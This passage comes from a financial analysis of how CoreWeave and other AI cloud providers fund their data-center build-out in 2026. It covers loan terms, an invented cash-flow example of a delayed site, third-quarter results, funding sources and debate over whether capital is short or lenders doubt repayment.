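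The newest loan, agreed in March 2026, is for $8.5 billion. CoreWeave can draw on it until 30 June 2027 and must repay it by March 2032. The amount it can draw depends on the cost of the equipment and on whether expected customer payments would exceed the loan payments by some margin. The customers whose payments back these loans are generally investment-grade companies. The March 2026 loan is non-recourse, so the lenders can seize the subsidiary's assets but, with a few exceptions, cannot pursue the parent company.

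### What happens when the site is late

Under the March loan, a site that meets its delivery requirements can qualify for a further "top-up" draw, and repayments start then. If a site misses its deadline, its repayments start on a preset date, even if no customer is paying yet. The subsidiary must also keep enough cash in reserve for the next three months of interest, repayments and running costs.

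An example with invented figures shows how these terms work together. A subsidiary buys $1 billion of servers for a site that should open in month 3. Lenders supply $700 million on delivery and promise $100 million more when the site opens, and the parent pays the rest. The customer will pay $38 million a month from month 5. Rent, staff and interest cost $12 million a month. Repayments add $13 million a month, starting in month 6 if the site is late. The reserve is $75 million, and the parent has budgeted for all bills before month 5.

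| Month | If the site doesn't open | Left in the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lenders hold back the $100 million top-up | $75 million |
| 5 | The customer's first payment doesn't come, and bills are $12 million | $63 million |
| 6 | Repayments begin, and bills rise to $25 million | $38 million |
| 7 | Bills are $25 million | $13 million |
| 8 | Bills are $25 million | $12 million short |

The subsidiary can just cover a three-month delay, with the customer's first payment arriving in month 8, but not a four-month delay. The example also optimistically assumes that the subsidiary can spend its reserve freely. A strict lender could treat an unfilled reserve as a breach of the loan, and the trouble would then start in month 5.

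Once the reserve is gone, the parent will put in more money if it has the cash and the site is worth saving. Otherwise the subsidiary has to ask the lenders for more time, for which they usually charge a fee or a higher interest rate. If they refuse, the subsidiary defaults, the whole loan falls due, and the lenders can take the chips and the contracts. They would often rather wait, because a half-finished site with an impatient customer is worth much less than a working one.

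Refinancing, or replacing an old loan with a new one, is hardest at this point. A company can borrow more cheaply against a site once it has a year of customer payments, but a late site has none to show lenders. The deadline for drawing on CoreWeave's March loan makes this worse. If a site due in spring 2027 slips past 30 June, CoreWeave can no longer use that loan for equipment it hasn't yet financed, and has to borrow at the rates available then.

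A parent company with several billion dollars can cover a delay at one site, but delays at ten would draw on its cash at the same time and might force it to sell unsecured bonds at 16%. Non-recourse terms give less protection than the March loan suggests, because $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt was recourse to the company at the end of September. The $41.6 billion figure comes from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the third-quarter results.

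### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

| July to September 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Net interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Cash from operations | $1.98 billion |
| Cash spent on equipment | $9.44 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$7.47 billion |
| Debt, end of September | $46.9 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $132.5 billion |
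| Power running | over 1.7 gigawatts |
| Power under contract | over 4.6 gigawatts |

Debt more than doubled in nine months, from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. Free cash flow became more negative each quarter.

About 2.9 gigawatts of CoreWeave's contracted power is not yet running. At $33 billion a gigawatt, the servers to fill it would cost about $96 billion, twice the company's debt. CoreWeave hasn't bought most of those servers, so most of that money is not tied up.

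CoreWeave brought some deliveries forward. It reported capital expenditure of $14.5 billion, above its forecast of $11.5 to $13.5 billion, and raised the bottom of its full-year range from $35 billion to $37 billion. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), it plans to install equipment and hand it to customers sooner than it had expected. But its target for power running at the end of the year stayed at just over 1.85 gigawatts. Global Data Center Hub concludes that the revenue forecast improved because of higher prices and a different mix of contracts, not extra megawatts.

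That looks right, but it doesn't explain the equipment. CoreWeave added a little over 200 megawatts in the quarter, which at $33 billion a gigawatt needs about $7 billion of servers, half of what it reported. The full-year figures fit far better, with $37 to $39 billion of spending for about one gigawatt of growth. Most likely, many of the third quarter's servers went into buildings that already had power. If so, CoreWeave had room ready before the chips arrived, the opposite of its position a year earlier.

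CoreWeave's earnings covered its interest before depreciation, which takes no cash, but not after it. The company earned about $2.3 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which left about $1.4 billion after interest. Once depreciation is deducted, interest was four times operating income, so Global Data Center Hub is correct about profit when it concludes that CoreWeave doesn't yet earn enough to cover what it has borrowed.

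In March, CoreWeave expected to repay $6.1 billion over the rest of 2026, or about $2 billion a quarter, and another $5.7 billion in 2027. Those figures exclude any later borrowing. CoreWeave can cover its interest with what customers pay it, but it needs new funds to repay its loans and build at the same time.

Interest will also rise. CoreWeave forecasts $1.05 to $1.15 billion for the fourth quarter. At its average cost of 7.9%, that corresponds to debt of very roughly $53 to $58 billion, so it evidently expects to go on borrowing. (The sum is rough because the interest line also includes charges on some leases and customer contracts.)

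Agrawal can refuse to borrow at 16% because none of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds fall due before June 2030, and its delayed-draw loans shrink as customers pay. A small neocloud with a bond or bank loan maturing in 2027 has to accept whatever rate lenders ask or find a buyer.

### Where the money could come from

Eleven days before Musk asked in November who would supply the extra cash, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts how the company would fund itself in 2027. Wheatley reports that most of the capital would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, with a "limited amount" of outside funding. Agrawal estimated that the parent company would take on less than $5 billion in new debt through 2027.

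CoreWeave's deferred revenue, the amount customers have paid or owe for service it has yet to deliver, rose by $2.13 billion in the third quarter. The newsletter Global Data Center Hub points out that this was more than all of CoreWeave's cash from operations. Some of the increase may be unpaid bills, although the newsletter treats it all as cash received. A company can record deferred revenue when it bills a customer who is bound to pay, and CoreWeave's unpaid customer bills rose by $1.74 billion in the same quarter.

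The company expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the three months from 10 November. Its third-quarter free cash flow would have been about minus $9.6 billion without such advances. If it keeps building at the same pace, the $9 billion would cover nearly all of the next quarter's cash shortfall.

More than $3 billion of it relates to servers that are already running, so building delays can't hold up that part. The remaining $6 billion or so may depend on sites that have yet to open. If a customer releases the money only when the supplier reaches some stage of the work, rather than on a fixed date, a delay would hold up the prepayment as well.

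The prepayments CoreWeave receives, like Oracle's, are partly loans from customers, and they can benefit both sides. CoreWeave avoids borrowing at 16%, while a customer that could earn 5% on government bonds gives up little by paying a year early and may get a discount or a better place in the queue.

For the industry as a whole, though, a prepayment mostly shifts the burden of funding the wait from one AI company to another, as happens when customers bring their own chips to Oracle. It adds new money only if the customer raises it from investors who would not have lent to the neocloud. If a hyperscaler prepays from its savings, the cash was already in the industry, but it reaches a company that needed it more.

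Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in January 2026 at $87.20 each. By August it owned close to 13% of the company, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the $2 billion will return to Nvidia as payment for chips, and critics call such deals circular. The deal still helps CoreWeave, which gets $2 billion of chips without borrowing for them. Nvidia recovers its money only if the shares hold their value.

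Server makers offer shorter-term credit. CoreWeave owed them $4.7 billion at the end of March 2026, up from $3.8 billion at the end of 2025. This credit helps with a delay as long as payment is due after the site opens, but if the opening slips by several months, the bill can come due first.

On 10 August Nvidia also announced a plan to "mobilize" $500 billion for AI infrastructure with the asset managers Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. The total is more than twice Musk's figure, but "mobilize" can include loans that the four firms would have made anyway. Apollo arranged the SpaceX financing and BlackRock was one of its anchor investors, so some of the money may already be committed. The plan increases how much the industry can borrow only to the extent that Nvidia's involvement persuades investors to make loans they otherwise wouldn't, for example because Nvidia guarantees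 part of the loan. As of November, three months after the announcement, some of CoreWeave's bonds had recently yielded more than 16%.

**Private lenders and banks** do bring in outside money, mainly from insurers, pension funds and depositors. The $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave closed in the third quarter was for customers on shorter contracts, which lenders had generally treated as a weaker basis for borrowing. The loan was small beside $9.4 billion of quarterly equipment spending, but it suggests that lenders were stretching their terms shortly before Musk said they had stopped.

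Banks may be nearing their own lending limits. According to an EconoTimes headline on 28 November, JPMorgan and Citi were seeking investors to take on some of the credit risk of their AI loans. In such a deal, the bank keeps the loan and pays an investor to absorb part of any loss, which usually frees the bank to lend more. Seeking such a deal can also mean that the bank thinks it has lent enough.

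Companies never have to repay money they raise by selling shares, so selling shares is the best way to fund a delay of unknown length. SpaceX, Oracle and Alphabet raised about $118 billion this way between June and September. None of the three is a neocloud, and all of them sold before the autumn decline.

CoreWeave has set up a program to sell up to 35 million shares. At the price Nvidia paid in January, that would raise $3.1 billion, or about a third of what CoreWeave spends on equipment in a quarter. In November, Anthropic was preparing its first public share sale, and it filed an amended prospectus on the 10th. Any money it raises from the public would be new to the industry, but would reach cloud companies only when Anthropic pays for compute. Prepayment would give a cloud company cash in the months before a site opens, when it needs it most. If Anthropic instead pays after delivery,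 the offering would make it a safer customer but wouldn't help fund those months.

| Source | Amount | Main condition | New money for AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayments to CoreWeave | $2.1 billion in the third quarter, about $9 billion expected next | CoreWeave must deliver the service later | mostly no, since the customer waits instead |
| Nvidia's purchase of CoreWeave shares | $2 billion | Nvidia must expect the shares to hold their value | yes, though much of it returns to Nvidia |
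| Credit from server makers | $4.7 billion owed by CoreWeave in March | fixed payment dates | yes, but only for a short time |
| Nvidia's plan with asset managers | $500 billion target | investors must agree to each deal | only what they would not have lent anyway |
| Loans backed by contracts | $2.6 billion closed, another planned | strong customers and sites that open | yes |
| CoreWeave's share program | up to 35 million shares | the share price | yes |

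CoreWeave's funding roughly covers its needs for the next few months, but the same can't be assumed of smaller AI clouds. Customers pay in advance only when they expect a supplier to survive, and Nvidia can rescue a limited number of companies.

### A shortage of capital, or of trust

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, told CNBC two days before Musk's October post that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure. According to Osmonbekov, Slok reasoned that AI companies compete for money with governments, which are borrowing heavily to cover their deficits.

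Conditions that autumn partly support him. *Fed Rate Hike Raises CRE Refinancing Pressure* (Valerija I., 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September and that the yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5%. *As 10-Year Treasury Yields Rise, Commercial Real Estate Reels* (Pascus, 2026) describes record federal deficits and yields last seen before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors who can earn 5% from the government will want a much higher return for lending to a data center.

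But government borrowing cannot explain most of the interest CoreWeave would have to pay. Of a 16% yield, about 5 percentage points match what the government pays, and investors want the other 11 or so for lending to CoreWeave rather than the government. For SpaceX, that extra was only about 3 points. A general shortage of capital would raise both companies' rates by similar amounts, so the difference must come mainly from how likely lenders think each company is to repay.

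Higher interest rates also add little to the cost of a company's existing loans. CoreWeave estimated in its first-quarter filing that a one-percentage-point change in rates would change its interest bill by about $32 million a quarter, so September's rise would have added about $8 million a quarter. Its debt has nearly doubled since then, but the effect is still small compared with $846 million.

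Apollo lends to AI companies, and lenders benefit when borrowers believe money is scarce. Slok may still be right, but Apollo's interest is a reason to rely more on what companies actually pay to borrow.

The research firm Gartner predicted on 14 October that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating by 2030 because they face cost pressure and have nothing to set them apart. It also calculated that data center owners need $8.6 trillion of revenue to cover their capital spending and financing costs, but forecast only $3.6 trillion of AI revenue linked to those data centers.

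If that is right, bridging loans will not save the industry, because it would never earn enough to repay them. It would be in the position of the second company in the opening example, whose customer pays too little. Gartner's comparison may understate the returns of owners such as Meta, which earns much of its return on AI through better-targeted advertising, because the $3.6 trillion may not include such gains. Neoclouds have no such income, so the gap matters more for them.

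The forecast that 80% of neoclouds will close is more plausible than it sounds. If Musk's 200 companies are the same 80%, there are about 250 neoclouds, and most of them must be tiny. If the 200 averaged 5 megawatts each, together they would have one gigawatt, less than CoreWeave alone is running. Many could disappear with little effect on the supply of compute, and a good number of those would be bought by other companies.

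For now, CoreWeave's own results suggest the opposite of Gartner's view. Management said that its prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, or nearly 38% in total. Older chips, from two generations that Nvidia has since replaced, cost 30 to 50% more to rent than in the previous quarter. If the industry already had more compute than customers would pay for, the old chips should have been the first to get cheaper. However, these figures come from remarks on a call with analysts, and the increases apply only to new and renewed contracts.

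CoreWeave's order book grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in the quarter. The company also delivered $3.7 billion of existing orders, so it signed about $32 billion of new business. Osmonbekov reports that $25 billion of that came early in the quarter, so most of it predates the autumn. The growth shows that customers wanted the capacity in the summer, but it is much weaker evidence of demand in October and November.

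Higher prices help a neocloud borrow, because the same chips support a larger loan, but they also make delays more costly. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 to $21 billion on about 1.85 gigawatts, or roughly $11 a watt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site that opens three months late loses about $277 million of revenue, compared with $229 million at the annual $9.15 a watt that Tunguz used.
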